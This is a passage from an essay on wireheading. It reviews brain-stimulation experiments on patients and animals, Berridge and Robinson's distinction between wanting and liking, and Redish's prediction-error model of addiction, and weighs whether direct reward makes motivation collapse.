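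There is even less evidence of consent in another Tulane experiment. In 1963 Heath's group published a report in *Science* on a 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight brain structures. The researchers gave him a lever and a button and varied which electrodes these operated, including some they had labelled "aversive". Koivuniemi and Otto (2014), in *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”*, point out that the report never mentions his consent, although it describes him as "clearly nonnormal".

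They use the case to test a definition of mind control. On their account, stimulating someone's brain is mind control if it changes the person's behaviour, the person did not consent to that change, and whoever controls the current intended it. The definition doesn't require malice, or even that the patient be displeased. It also covers Niven's tasp, which someone hiding behind a bush can use to give a stranger a burst of joy.

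Baumeister (2000) records in *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* that nearly all accounts of Heath's programme praised it for almost twenty years. Heath's biographer Lone Frank, interviewed by History News Network, thinks that critics now judge him by present standards. That objection applies less easily to Baumeister, who told Colvile that the experiments were "dubious and precarious" even by the standards of their time, and that some of them could not have been for the patient's benefit.

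The relationship between Heath and his patients also makes the results less reliable. Some people told Valenstein that many patients pressed only because they thought Heath wanted them to. James Eaton, a colleague, described a similar problem in earlier experiments in Heath's laboratory with a substance called taraxein. Heath believed he had found it in the blood of people with schizophrenia and that injecting it into others brought on the illness. Eaton said the subjects acted mad because they realised Heath expected it, and that nothing happened when other doctors gave the injection.

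B-19 may have done much of his pressing to please Heath. This explains his protests when the box was taken away less well, since a man who pressed only to please his doctor could have been relieved to hand it back. Historians can't check Heath's films and records because Tulane has closed the archive.

### Pleasant places and unpleasant ones

Delgado found pleasant effects in three of his patients with epilepsy, none of whom controlled the current themselves. Two of them, women aged 36 and 30, were reserved when the current was off. During stimulation, the older woman giggled, said she enjoyed the tingling on her left side "very much", and finally said she wanted to marry her therapist. The younger woman relaxed and became far more talkative.

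Delgado's third case is better evidence because he stimulated the brain on a fixed schedule. During a ninety-minute interview, he gave an 11-year-old boy a five-second burst of current about every four minutes, at various points in the brain. The boy said that he felt good after eight of the sixteen bursts at one point on the left temporal lobe, and told the interviewer, "You can keep me here longer when you give me these". He made no such remarks during the 22 minutes when Delgado stimulated other points.

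In another of Delgado's experiments, a quiet epileptic patient began joking and singing flamenco within half a minute of stimulation to the caudate nucleus, and his cheerfulness lasted about ten minutes. Koivuniemi and Otto call the first occasion an accident because nobody could have predicted the effect. But Delgado's team knew what the stimulation would do when they repeated it in other sessions, and they did not record that the patient wanted it.

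The Norwegian researcher Carl Sem-Jacobsen worked on a larger scale. He tested 643 electrode contacts in 65 patients with schizophrenia or Parkinson's disease, and Delgado gives the results:

| Response to the current | Contacts |
|---|---|
| Relaxed, at ease, sometimes a little sleepy | 360 |
| Good mood, smiling, slight euphoria | 31 |
| Strong euphoria, laughing aloud, wanting more | 8 |
| Sometimes pleasant, sometimes unpleasant | 38 |
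| Enjoyment, then complete satisfaction | 3 |
| Anxiety, sadness, fear or other distress | about 200 |

Most of the pleasant sites only made people comfortable. Just over one contact in a hundred produced anything like the rapture in the stories, and about 25 times as many caused distress. At the three sites in the fifth row, which Sem-Jacobsen labelled "orgasm", the patients wanted no more stimulation for some time afterwards. The argument for motivational collapse assumes that the current never satiates, which was not true at those sites.

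### The woman with the dial

The closest real case to Niven's armchair came from a treatment for chronic pain. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in the right side of her thalamus. She controlled the strength of the current with a dial, and soon after the operation discovered that the current produced erotic sensations as well as pain relief. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) reprints the main part of the case history.

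She got the most pleasure by leaving the current on at three-quarters of its maximum and adding short bursts at full strength. These aroused her but did not bring her to orgasm. They sometimes also made her heart race and caused neurological symptoms, but she carried on. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her family and hygiene. She developed a chronic ulcer on the fingertip that turned the dial, and she often tampered with the device to increase the current.

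At times she begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, as a user who foresees the danger might be expected to do. This failed because she demanded it back after a short break and her family gave in.

The compulsive use lasted more than two years. In the last two, it came with attacks of anxiety, a sense of being detached from herself and, in the words of the case history, "virtually complete inactivity". She also had periods of drinking far more water than her body needed, so the stimulation had not removed her thirst.

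Portenoy and colleagues concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation. The case supports this, although the current also relieved the patient's pain. When she handed over the stimulator, she may have lost that relief as well as the pleasure, and some of her demands to have it back may have been for the relief. The bursts at full strength and the tampering are harder to explain by pain.

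Mind Hacks also mentions a 2005 report of a man with Parkinson's disease who grew fond of the morphine-like feeling he got from switching his stimulator off and on. The pleasure came with the change, so leaving the current on would not have given him as much pleasure.

### Deep brain stimulation

Deep brain stimulation is a standard treatment for Parkinson's disease and severe tremor. A surgeon passes a thin lead with several metal contacts into a chosen part of the brain and runs a wire under the skin to a battery-powered pulse generator below the collarbone. The generator typically sends over a hundred short pulses a second, day and night. Doctors still debate how this helps. Some think the pulses disrupt faulty signals, much as destroying the tissue would, except that the effect ends when the current stops.

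Nobody can predict exactly what a given electrode contact will do in a given brain. The team therefore watches the patient, who is often awake during surgery, and later adjusts the strength, length and rate of the pulses. Patients can usually switch the device off or choose among settings that a clinician has approved.

Unlike a rat with a lever, they receive the current whatever they do, so it rewards no particular action, and they can't turn it up for a burst of pleasure. They are more like the rats that received continuous stimulation for six weeks and went on eating.

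Pleasure still occurs as a side effect. *What's in a "Smile?"* (2004) describes a patient who felt euphoric and smiled on the side of the face opposite the electrode when surgeons stimulated the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens. Some surgical teams now watch for that smile as a sign that they have found the right place. A small error can have the opposite effect. In one woman with Parkinson's disease, current two millimetres below the site that relieved her symptoms caused severe depression, which lifted when her doctors stopped the stimulation.

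Milder changes in mood are more common. In *Mood Response to Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus*, 24 people with Parkinson's disease reported better mood, less anxiety and less apathy when the current was on. The drop in apathy is hard to reconcile with the idea that any artificial lift in mood makes people less motivated.

Some patients treated with deep brain stimulation develop hypomania, a state of high energy, little sleep and poor judgement, or full mania. In 2004 the Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a man of 62 whose stimulator relieved his Parkinson's symptoms but made him manic. He could move about while it was on, but he was running up debts and could not make sound decisions. His doctors switched it off, which left him lucid but bedridden, and asked him to choose. He chose to have the stimulation, which meant being admitted to a psychiatric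 hospital.

He at least chose with a clear head, which addicts usually do not. But he wanted to be able to move, and he might have refused the current if it had offered only mania.

### The patient who asked to be a little happier

A 33-year-old German man did ask for the good feeling itself. He had an implant in the nucleus accumbens for obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety, and it had worked well. When its battery needed replacing, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tested settings from one to five volts and asked him to rate how he felt. Lone Frank tells the story in Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*.

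At one volt the patient rated his happiness at about 2 out of 10 and his anxiety at 8. At four volts his happiness was 10 and his anxiety had gone, and he compared the feeling to being high on drugs. At five volts he said the feeling was fantastic but a bit too much, and his anxiety rose to 7. He and Synofzik agreed on three volts. The next day, before going home, he asked for a slightly higher voltage because he wanted to be a bit happier in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused and told him that a person needs room for ordinary ups and downs.

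Synofzik and two colleagues published a discussion of the case in 2012. They found no convincing objection in principle to using stimulation to make people happier, even healthy people, but thought the surgical risks, the cost and the lack of evidence about benefits weighed against it for now. Those reasons are much weaker for someone who already has the implant and wants a small change to a setting. The better argument for refusing him is that too high a setting can cause hypomania, and he might not notice.

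He had felt the maximum and did not ask to return to it. Stein and Ray's rats also kept their current within a range when they could have raised it. His anxiety at five volts suggests one reason an animal might do so.

### Trials for depression and addiction

Controlled trials of brain stimulation for depression have mostly disappointed, which suggests that current to the reward system does not reliably produce bliss. Darin Dougherty and colleagues (2015) implanted electrodes near the ventral striatum in 30 people with severe depression and left the current off in half of them for 16 weeks. Three of the 15 who got current improved substantially, as did two of the 14 assessed without it. Paul Holtzheimer and colleagues (2017) tested stimulation of a region beneath the front of the cingulate cortex in 90 people. After six months, 20 per cent of those with the current on had responded, compared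 with 17 per cent of those with it off.

In the larger trial, about half the patients had improved after two years of stimulation, but by then all of them were receiving it and knew it. The same caution applies to a study that Valerie Voon of Cambridge University and colleagues in Shanghai published in 2025. They stimulated the nucleus accumbens and a neighbouring structure in 26 people whose depression had resisted other treatment. Thirteen responded, nine of them well enough to count as in remission. Doctors keep trying partly because they can undo the treatment. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, a 2025 review, contrasts this with the permanent effects of the lobotomy and its successors.

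The modest results also show that ordinary treatment is very different from wireheading. Patients who felt euphoria similar to B-19's would have known at once that their current was on, and would probably not have rated themselves as depressed as the people without it. Clinicians generally avoid settings that cause euphoria, so these trials test a much weaker current than the stories describe.

A newer approach is to look for the right place to stimulate in each patient. *Brain Stimulation's Complex Emotional Effects* (Neuroskeptic, 2021) describes how Katherine Scangos and colleagues put ten temporary electrodes into the brain of a 36-year-old woman with severe depression and found a wide variety of emotional responses. They later gave her an implant that detects a pattern of activity linked to her symptoms and responds with a short burst of current, and her depression lifted. The design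 is close to the one that goes wrong in *The Terminal Man*, where the bursts reward the brain for producing seizures.

Doctors treating addiction stimulate the reward system to make people want something less. The idea came partly from a chance observation. Koivuniemi and Otto describe a man who received stimulation of the nucleus accumbens for an anxiety disorder. His anxiety did not improve, but he largely stopped drinking. Heldmann, Berding and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Brain Stimulation of Nucleus Accumbens Region in Alcoholism Affects Reward Processing*, tested another man with severe alcoholism on a gambling task. He bet more cautiously with the current on than off.

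Patrick Bach and colleagues (2023) then ran a randomised trial on 12 people with alcohol dependence. The main measure was how long they stayed continuously abstinent, and this was not significantly longer with active stimulation. Those who received active stimulation did have more abstinent days and less craving, but the trial was too small to settle whether the treatment works.

### How the record compares with the stories

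Nobody is known to have starved under the current, but this is limited evidence of safety because nobody has been left alone with it in Owen Jennison's circumstances. The man with narcolepsy kept his button for months and went on working, but the current frustrated him as well as pleasing him. Heath's staff took B-19's button away after a few hours, and the woman with the dial had a family around her. If she had lived alone, almost completely inactive, she might have been in danger.

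She is also the only clear case here of a person whose use became compulsive and stayed so for years. Nobody seems to have counted the people who control a current they find rewarding, so the risk to them is hard to estimate. Surgeons had given deep brain stimulation to more than 160,000 people by 2019, but using that total would make the risk look too small, because nearly all of those people had electrodes placed to treat movement disorders and very few could raise the current at will. Doctors are also far more likely to publish a case like hers than one in which a patient tried the button and lost interest.

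Several real patients wanted less of the current, unlike Niven's addicts, who never find it too strong. The woman begged for limits, the man in Germany found five volts too much, and some of Sem-Jacobsen's patients had had enough.

All these people were ill, so their responses could overstate or understate the current's appeal to healthy people. A patient on a back ward has little to do and few pleasures to give up for the current. Heath admitted that septal stimulation had much less effect on people who already felt happy and contented. But severe depression can blunt people's response to every kind of reward, and a healthy person might find some sites more attractive than these patients did.

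The position of the electrode matters at least as much. The rats that pressed thousands of times an hour mostly had electrodes in or near the hypothalamus. Heath's best-known patients pressed to stimulate the septal area, and rats stimulated there were calmer and kept working for food. In the nearest human test of the stronger sites, Thomas Schlaepfer and colleagues (2013) stimulated a branch of the medial forebrain bundle in seven people with severe depression. Six improved, most of them within days. In the group's earlier work on the nucleus accumbens, one patient remarked soon after the current came on that he was in Cologne and had never seen the cathedral. He went the next day. Neither he nor the seven later patients had a lever, so their doctors could observe how a steady current affected the patients' other interests, but not how hard they would have worked for more.

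## Does the current give pleasure, or only the urge for more?

The German patient felt happiest at four volts but did not ask to go back to that setting. The woman with the dial kept going back to hers for years, despite attacks of anxiety. The comparison is rough because he had no dial, but if people went back to the current because they enjoyed it, he would seem more likely to become addicted. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, have argued for more than thirty years that the brain produces wanting and liking by different means. If they are right, a wire could greatly increase a person's desire for the current without making it more enjoyable.

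When Berridge and Robinson began their research, most researchers thought dopamine was the brain's pleasure chemical. Roy Wise had proposed in 1980 that it turns sensations into what people feel as "pleasure, euphoria or 'yumminess'". Many self-stimulation electrodes cause a surge of dopamine, so his theory also seemed to explain why Olds's rats pressed the lever. Berridge and Robinson believed it too, until Berridge's experiments on taste contradicted it.

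### Reading a rat's face

Berridge needed a measure of pleasure that didn't depend on how hard an animal would work, so he used facial expressions. Newborn babies relax their faces and lick their lips when they taste sugar, and gape at something bitter. Apes, monkeys and rats make similar faces. Castro, Cole and Berridge (2015), in *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, explain how the test works in rats. The experimenter runs a solution into the rat's mouth through a small tube, then counts tongue protrusions and paw licks as signs of 'liking', and gapes and chin rubs as signs of disgust. The rat doesn't have to approach the food or choose to eat it, so the test works even on a rat with no urge to eat.

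In an intact rat, these faces reflect how good a taste is for that animal at that moment. Very salty water normally makes a rat gape, but a rat that is short of salt licks its lips at it. A rat gapes at sugar if it has learned to associate it with nausea. The faces alone could be reflexes, since rats can still make them after surgeons have cut the brainstem off from the rest of the brain. But those rats no longer respond differently to sweetness when hungry, and they can't learn a new aversion. Berridge puts 'liking' in quotation marks to leave open whether the rat consciously feels anything.

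In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) recall the first surprising result, which came from rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in their striatum, including the nucleus accumbens, to a nerve poison. The rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. Yet when the experimenters put sugar solution in their mouths, they licked their lips as much as normal rats did. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste after it had made them ill, so the poison had not just left them with one fixed expression.

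Without help, these rats would have starved beside food they liked. Like Niven's Owen Jennison, they neglected food, but they did so because they had lost the desire for any reward, whereas a single desire had displaced his others.

People can also want a reward less without liking it less. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they are apathetic about getting them. Drugs that suppress dopamine make people want cocaine less without reducing how pleasant they find it. Wise eventually withdrew his theory. Berridge and Kringelbach quote his later conclusion that "pleasure is not a necessary correlate of dopamine elevations".

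### Eating more and liking it no better

The rats without dopamine showed that liking can survive when wanting is gone. The reverse case, in which stimulation increases wanting alone, matters more for wireheading. Rats eagerly stimulate their own lateral hypothalamus, and current there also makes many of them eat. The psychologist Bartley Hoebel suggested in the 1980s that they ate because the current made food taste better, and that this might be partly why the current was rewarding.

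Berridge and Elliot Valenstein tested the idea in 1991. During stimulation, their rats ate more than four times as much as usual. But the rats did not lick their lips more often when given sugar, and if anything they gaped more, as if it had turned slightly bitter.

This is good evidence against Hoebel's explanation of the eating. It is weaker evidence about self-stimulation, because the current might be pleasant in itself without making sugar taste better. Berridge and Kringelbach accept this, so they turned to reports from patients.

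### Hedonic hotspots

Berridge's laboratory also found several places in the brain where stimulation does increase liking, and calls them *hedonic hotspots*. Each is about a cubic millimetre in a rat, and perhaps a cubic centimetre in a person if its size scales with the brain. The best-studied one takes up about a tenth of the nucleus accumbens. When experimenters injected an opioid drug there, rats licked their lips at least twice as often when they tasted sugar. Injecting a drug that boosts dopamine at the same spot made the rats want to eat more but did not change their facial expressions.

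A "coldspot" lies further back in the nucleus accumbens. Opioids there made rats as eager to eat as opioids in the hotspot did, but halved their signs of liking. Measuring only how much the rats ate would not have revealed this difference.

Another hotspot lies in the ventral pallidum, a neighbouring structure. Rats with damage there gape at sugar as though it were disgusting. The two hotspots must work together, because blocking opioid signals in either one stops an injection in the other from increasing liking. In early work with light-sensitive neurons, stimulating the pallidal hotspot also doubled the rats' signs of liking for sweetness. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to producing pleasure with a wire, though the light only enhanced the pleasure of sugar.

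Berridge describes the brain's liking system as small and easily disrupted, and its wanting system as large and robust. A surgeon who placed an electrode without knowing about hotspots would therefore be more likely to produce an urge than pleasure. The result would also depend on which chemical signals the current released, since a hotspot responds to only some of them.

### Were the patients enjoying themselves?

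Pressing rates in the 1950s experiments can't establish whether the current felt good to the rats. Most of the fastest rats had electrodes in or near the hypothalamus, where Berridge and Valenstein found that stimulation made rats eat more without liking the food more. Even Olds wrote in his last publication, in 1977, that it was still unknown whether there was a common factor such as pleasure.

Many patients said that the current felt good, but Berridge and Kringelbach suggest that some may have mistaken an intense urge for enjoyment. A person who suddenly finds everything in the room attractive and every activity worth doing might well call that feeling euphoria. The current left Heath's patient with narcolepsy frustrated, which could fit this explanation.

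However, a theory is hard to test if any report of pleasure can be reinterpreted as disguised wanting, and some cases are difficult to explain that way. At three of Sem-Jacobsen's electrode contacts, people enjoyed the current and then wanted no more of it for some time. They can't have mistaken an urge for pleasure when they no longer had the urge. The patient who smiled during stimulation of the ventral striatum also felt euphoric, and a smile is the kind of evidence that Berridge accepts from babies.

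Several researchers still connect dopamine with pleasure. Robinson and Berridge object that in 2016 Nora Volkow and colleagues attributed the fading of euphoria in addiction to weaker dopamine release. A possible compromise is that dopamine produces real pleasure, but only indirectly. Cocaine raises dopamine directly, but it also leads the brain to release its own opioids, which may act on the hotspots. An electric current could do the same. On this view, the pleasure may fade with repeated use while the wanting grows.

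B-19's pressing and protests are evidence that he wanted the current, and his reports of pleasure are evidence that he liked it. He may well have liked it, because the area Heath called "septal" included parts of the nucleus accumbens and ventral pallidum, but nobody can now establish whether his electrode reached a hotspot. Strong wanting and moderate liking would be enough to explain his behaviour.

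Self-reports can also miss wanting. In an experiment by Marian Fischman that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users chose between a button for a very low dose and one for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and that they were sampling them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. So a person can work for a reward without enjoying it and without noticing that they prefer it.

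### How surprise teaches

Wanting explains why the lever attracts a rat, but the rat first has to learn that this lever, and not the wall beside it, brings the current. Many neuroscientists think dopamine's main job is to drive this kind of learning. Their theory starts from the *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward an agent receives and the reward it expected:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

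Here s is the situation the agent is leaving and s′ is the one it enters. V is the value the agent has learned to assign to a situation, meaning the future reward it expects from there. The reward it receives on the way is r. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. δ is the error: positive if things went better than expected, negative if they went worse, and zero if the agent predicted them correctly. After each step the agent corrects its estimate by a fraction of the error, called the learning rate, η:

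V(s) ← V(s) + ηδ

Suppose a rat presses a lever for a drop of sugar worth 1, and nothing follows the sugar, so V(s′) is 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, each press halves the error:

| Press | Value before | Error (δ) | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.94 |

The value approaches 1 and stays there. The rat goes on getting its sugar, but has nothing more to learn from it.

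If a tone sounds at unpredictable times and sugar follows it, the error moves from the sugar to the tone. Once the tone has a value of 1, with γ at 0.9, its arrival gives an error of 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. The sugar then gives an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the sugar doesn't come, the error is −1.

Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported in 1997 that many dopamine neurons in macaques fired at an unexpected reward, or at a cue that predicted one. The neurons did not respond to a fully expected reward, and they fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) gives the share of recorded neurons that showed this pattern as 55 to 80 per cent.

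The rats without dopamine fit this theory less well, because they could still learn that a sweet taste had become disgusting. Berridge and Kringelbach also object that most experiments keep the animals equally hungry or thirsty throughout, so a signal for how much reward the animal has learned to expect looks the same as a signal for how much it wants the reward now. When hunger or thirst varies, dopamine activity often changes with it.

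### A surge that never becomes expected

In 2004 the neuroscientist A. David Redish asked what would happen to such a learner if a drug tampered with the error itself. Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, assumed that cocaine causes a surge of dopamine, D, however well the user predicts the dose. Leaving aside a detail about waiting time, the error becomes:

δ = max(r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D)

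"Max" means the larger of the two quantities is used. At first the drug behaves like an ordinary reward with a small bonus. As the user comes to expect more, the first quantity shrinks, but the second keeps the error from falling below D, so the brain learns every time that the drug was better than expected.

Redish's model was written for drugs, but it applies at least as naturally to a wire. Suppose an agent has one lever for food worth 2 and another for current worth 1 with a surge of 0.2. It tries each lever once per round, with a learning rate of 0.5.

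| Round | Error, food | Value, food | Error, current | Value, current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.75 | 0.30 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.88 | 0.20 | 1.15 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 1.99 | 0.20 | 1.55 |
| 12 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 1.95 |
| 13 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 2.05 |

If the agent can now choose freely and always presses the lever with the higher value, it will stop choosing food after round 13, even though food is still worth twice as much. Each further press adds another 0.1 to the value of the current. Redish's own agents chose in proportion to value, so they would shift away from food more gradually. With these numbers, they would pick food about half the time at round 13, but only about 2 per cent of the time after a thousand presses for current.

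The example leaves out hunger. Suppose food becomes worth 4 after a long fast, and the agent's estimate rises at once to match. The agent will go back to eating unless it has already made another 20 presses, which would raise its estimate of the current's value to 4.05. Whether it starves therefore depends on whether pressing raises its estimate for the current faster than hunger raises its estimate for food, and pressing thousands of times an hour, as a rat does, strongly favors the current.

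Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that values really grow without limit, because the brain adapts to repeated doses. He tried a version of his model in which each dose made dopamine 1 per cent less effective. Values then stayed finite, but the agents behaved much as before. A limit may also be too high to stop the agent from preferring the current to food. In the two-lever example, if the surge alone weakened by 1 per cent with each press, the value of the current would level off just under 11, more than five times that of food.

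Even Redish's addicts responded to incentives. They chose the drug less often when the alternative was better, as cocaine users do when a clinic offers them vouchers for abstaining. They also bought less when the price rose, though their demand for the drug fell only about half as steeply as demand for natural rewards.

### Does a fully expected drug still teach?

Researchers can test the model with a procedure called *blocking*, which Leon Kamin discovered in rats in the 1960s. First a tone always precedes food, until the rat fully expects the food. Then a light comes on with the tone, and the same food follows. The rat learns little or nothing about the light, because the tone already predicts the food, leaving no prediction error.

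In Redish's model the prediction error after cocaine can't be zero, so a rat that has already learned one signal for the drug should still learn about a new one, such as a light. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007) tested this in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus* and found that the earlier signal blocked learning about the new one, as it would have with food. This is serious evidence against the model, because Redish had named blocking in advance as a test.

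Another of his predictions, that experienced users should show two dopamine surges if cocaine raises dopamine directly, has better support. One surge should come at the cue and one from the drug, and researchers had already measured both in rats that gave themselves cocaine. But *Disordered gambling* notes that results in people have been less clear. It also raises the objection that gamblers become addicted without taking any drug.

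*Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* offers the possible answer that an unpredictable reward also keeps producing errors. But if a machine pays 1 half the time and nothing otherwise, the gambler comes to expect 0.5, and the errors of +0.5 and −0.5 cancel out, whereas Redish's surge is always positive. For gambling to have the same effect, losses would have to change the gambler's expectation less than wins do. That is possible, since dopamine neurons can greatly increase their firing rate but can't lower it below zero.

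The best evidence for the model's central idea comes from activating neurons with light. Steinberg and colleagues (2013) repeated the blocking procedure with rats and sugar, but used light to activate the rats' dopamine neurons when the expected sugar arrived. The rats then learned about the added cue, which they normally would not. Activating the neurons when expected sugar failed to come also made the rats slower to give up on it.

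So an artificial surge could do what cocaine had not done in 2007. The reason may be timing, since light activates the neurons briefly, just as the reward arrives, while cocaine takes longer to act and stays in the brain for minutes. Repeated cocaine use also changes the signal. In work described in NIDA's *Featured Paper of the Month* (2019), the dopamine neurons of rats that had given themselves cocaine responded weakly, and at the wrong moment, to an unexpected reward, and did not quieten when an expected reward did not come. A wire is more like the light than the drug, so Redish's model may describe a wirehead better than it describes the cocaine users he had in mind.

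Steinberg and colleagues showed that a dopamine surge can teach an animal something new, but they did not show that repeated surges keep raising the value of the current. Shizgal's rats are evidence against that stronger claim. They chose sugar over a weak current, and his methods rely on such preferences staying steady enough to measure. If every burst made the current a little more valuable, the rats should eventually prefer even a weak one to sugar.

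Pressing rates may also exaggerate how much animals value a reward. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* reports an experiment in which rats had to work harder for each successive reward of cocaine or sweetened water. When the experimenters added a ten-minute wait after each reward, the rats worked much less for cocaine but just as hard for sweetened water. Part of their earlier effort for cocaine had come from the drug's stimulant effect. A rat that gets a burst of current every second has no such wait, so some of its pressing could come from a similar effect of the current.

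Recent research has made dopamine's role more complicated. Dudhabhate and Costa consider the resemblance between dopamine activity and prediction errors one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience, but they think the field is probably moving to a new theory. Some dopamine neurons respond when one reward replaces another of equal value. Dopamine also helps animals learn about events that involve no reward, and Costa and colleagues reported in 2025 that dopamine in the striatum signals errors about several kinds of information. If a surge can signal a change as well as a better-than-expected outcome, a wire might teach an animal that the lever matters without raising the lever's value with each press, and the two-lever agent would then have no reason to abandon food.

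### Bliss, craving or habit

If Wise's original theory were true, the typical wirehead would be blissful, like Niven's smiling man in the armchair. The evidence since 1980 makes that bliss unlikely if the wire mainly drives dopamine. A current that reaches a hotspot might produce it, but then it is less clear that the man would starve, because pleasure alone doesn't keep a person pressing, and Sem-Jacobsen's most satisfied patients stopped.

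Berridge and Robinson's theory predicts that a wirehead would crave the current but get little or no joy from it, and that the craving would get worse. In some users, repeated drug-taking makes the dopamine system more reactive to anything associated with the drug, and the change can last for years. In rats, binges with breaks between them produce this effect more strongly than steady use does. If the same is true of electric current, a user who limits it with a timer might strengthen his own craving.

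Redish's model is harder to classify. He writes that the value in his equations is closer to wanting than to liking, which again suggests craving. But the agent only compares two numbers, and the arithmetic doesn't require it to feel an urge. Taken literally, the model predicts a wirehead who picks up the plug, perhaps calmly, because past learning has ranked it first. *Drug-dominated dopamine circuits spiral addicts down to a cognitive/behavioral conflict* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2012) develops this into a model of the merely habitual user, in which drugs inflate values at the level of habits while the person's considered opinion of the drug stays low.

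Habits of this kind exist. Robinson and Berridge retell a story from the psychologist Edwin Guthrie, who was telling a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid smoking. The visitor pointed out that Guthrie had finished the apple and was already smoking. But habit alone explains addiction poorly, since getting a drug takes constant improvisation. Shimomura, Kato and Morita (2021), in *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, also judge that studies of people have not convincingly shown habit taking over. The woman who tampered with her stimulator to get more current was not acting absent-mindedly. The rats do not seem to have been acting out of habit either, because they soon stopped pressing a lever that no longer delivered current.

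Learning and craving probably both contribute to the rats' behaviour. Olds's maze rats must have remembered the value of the goal overnight. But when a free shock restarts lever pressing, it seems to revive an urge, since the rat already knows what the lever does. Redish later moved away from a single explanation. *Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process* (Redish, Jensen and Johnson, 2008) attributes addiction to several different failures in decision-making.

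The best-supported prediction is therefore that stimulation produces craving without joy at most of the sites where animals press fastest, but the craving can sometimes be resisted. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction Between Choice and Compulsion*, point out that people who can't control their dopamine system may still control how it affects their actions, just as they can't choose what they see but can choose how to respond to it. The woman with the dial showed some of this control when she asked her family to limit her use of it, though her control did not last.

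## Does direct reward defeat the purpose of motivation?

An obvious objection to wireheading is that it defeats the purpose of motivation. Motivation exists to get people to do useful things, and a wirehead gets the reward while doing nothing.

The "purpose" of motivation can mean three things. The first is its biological function, in that motivation spread among our ancestors because it helped them survive and have children. The second is guidance, since reward teaches an animal which actions to repeat and which options to choose. The third is the person's own ends, such as finishing a degree or seeing a sick brother recover.

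Suppose a woman of thirty uses a wire for two hours every evening. She eats properly and does her job well, but she has stopped going out, so she never meets the man with whom she would have had three children. The wire has defeated the biological function of her motivation almost as thoroughly as killing her would have. Whether it has defeated her own goals depends on what they are. If she had always wanted a family, she has lost a great deal. If she never wanted children, she is more like someone who uses contraception. Sexual desire evolved because it led to children, yet few people on the pill think they are cheating themselves. The case is harder if she wanted a family at thirty but the wire gradually removed the wish, so that at forty she doesn't miss it. People can reasonably disagree about which of her wishes should count.

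It is harder to judge whether direct reward misguides a person, because a signal can mislead only about something in particular. *Pleasure and Desire* argues that pleasure carries information about what is adaptive, and that this explains its role in decisions and learning. By that standard, the current misleads the woman every evening about what is adaptive. But if she wants the current itself, then judged by her own ends, she has correctly learned where to find it.

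### Does the argument for collapse hold?

The argument for motivational collapse begins with biological function and ends with a prediction about behaviour, so the experiments can test most of it.

The argument's opening premise, that reward normally comes only from useful acts, is roughly true, but sugar and cigarettes are exceptions, and people also reward themselves without doing anything. The psychiatrist George Ainslie proposes that memories, fantasies and plans must generate reward inside the brain, because otherwise they could not compete for attention. If he is right, everyone has always had some direct access to reward, and since people who daydream still stop to eat, such access is not enough by itself to make motivation collapse.

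The next premise is that the current delivers reward without the useful acts that normally lead to it. This premise is true almost by definition if "reward" means reinforcement, but if "reward" means enjoyment, it may be false at the brain sites where animals press the lever fastest.

The claims that the current outcompetes every other reward and that it never satiates are each true of some electrode sites. Rats with hypothalamic electrodes gave up food during short sessions and pressed the lever for as long as they could stay awake. But rats with septal electrodes kept working for food, Shizgal's rats preferred sugar to a weak current, and some of Sem-Jacobsen's patients reached a point where they wanted no more stimulation. Both claims could perhaps hold for a wire designed to be as dangerous as possible, but probably not for one that a surgeon implanted for another purpose.

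The argument also assumes that using the wire leaves no room for other activity and that the user makes no plans. These assumptions are the easiest to avoid. Rats with constant access to food and current still ate and slept, and the woman with the dial foresaw the danger and asked for limits, though she could not keep to them. Collapse is therefore a plausible prediction for someone who lives alone and has a strong current, a bad electrode site and no enforced breaks.

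Fatigue most reliably interrupts self-stimulation, and even Olds's most persistent rat slept after 26 hours. Hunger usually draws animals away from the current too if food stays within reach, although at some electrode sites it also makes the current more attractive. Pain stops some animals but not others, as the Geneva mice showed.

The animal's schedule seems to matter at least as much as the strength of the reward. In the short-session experiments, rats starved because the current and the food were available only during the same few minutes each day. With drugs, animals can die even when access is almost continuous. *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*, by Alexey Turchin and a co-author, quotes a 1976 study in which Johanson and colleagues let monkeys inject themselves with stimulants for 23 hours a day. Most of those given cocaine or amphetamines died within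 five days. Of five monkeys given diethylpropion, another stimulant, three survived the experiment, which lasted about a month. One monkey ate little at first but was back to its usual amount by day 13 while still taking the drug. Another never ate more than a fifth of its normal food and probably starved.

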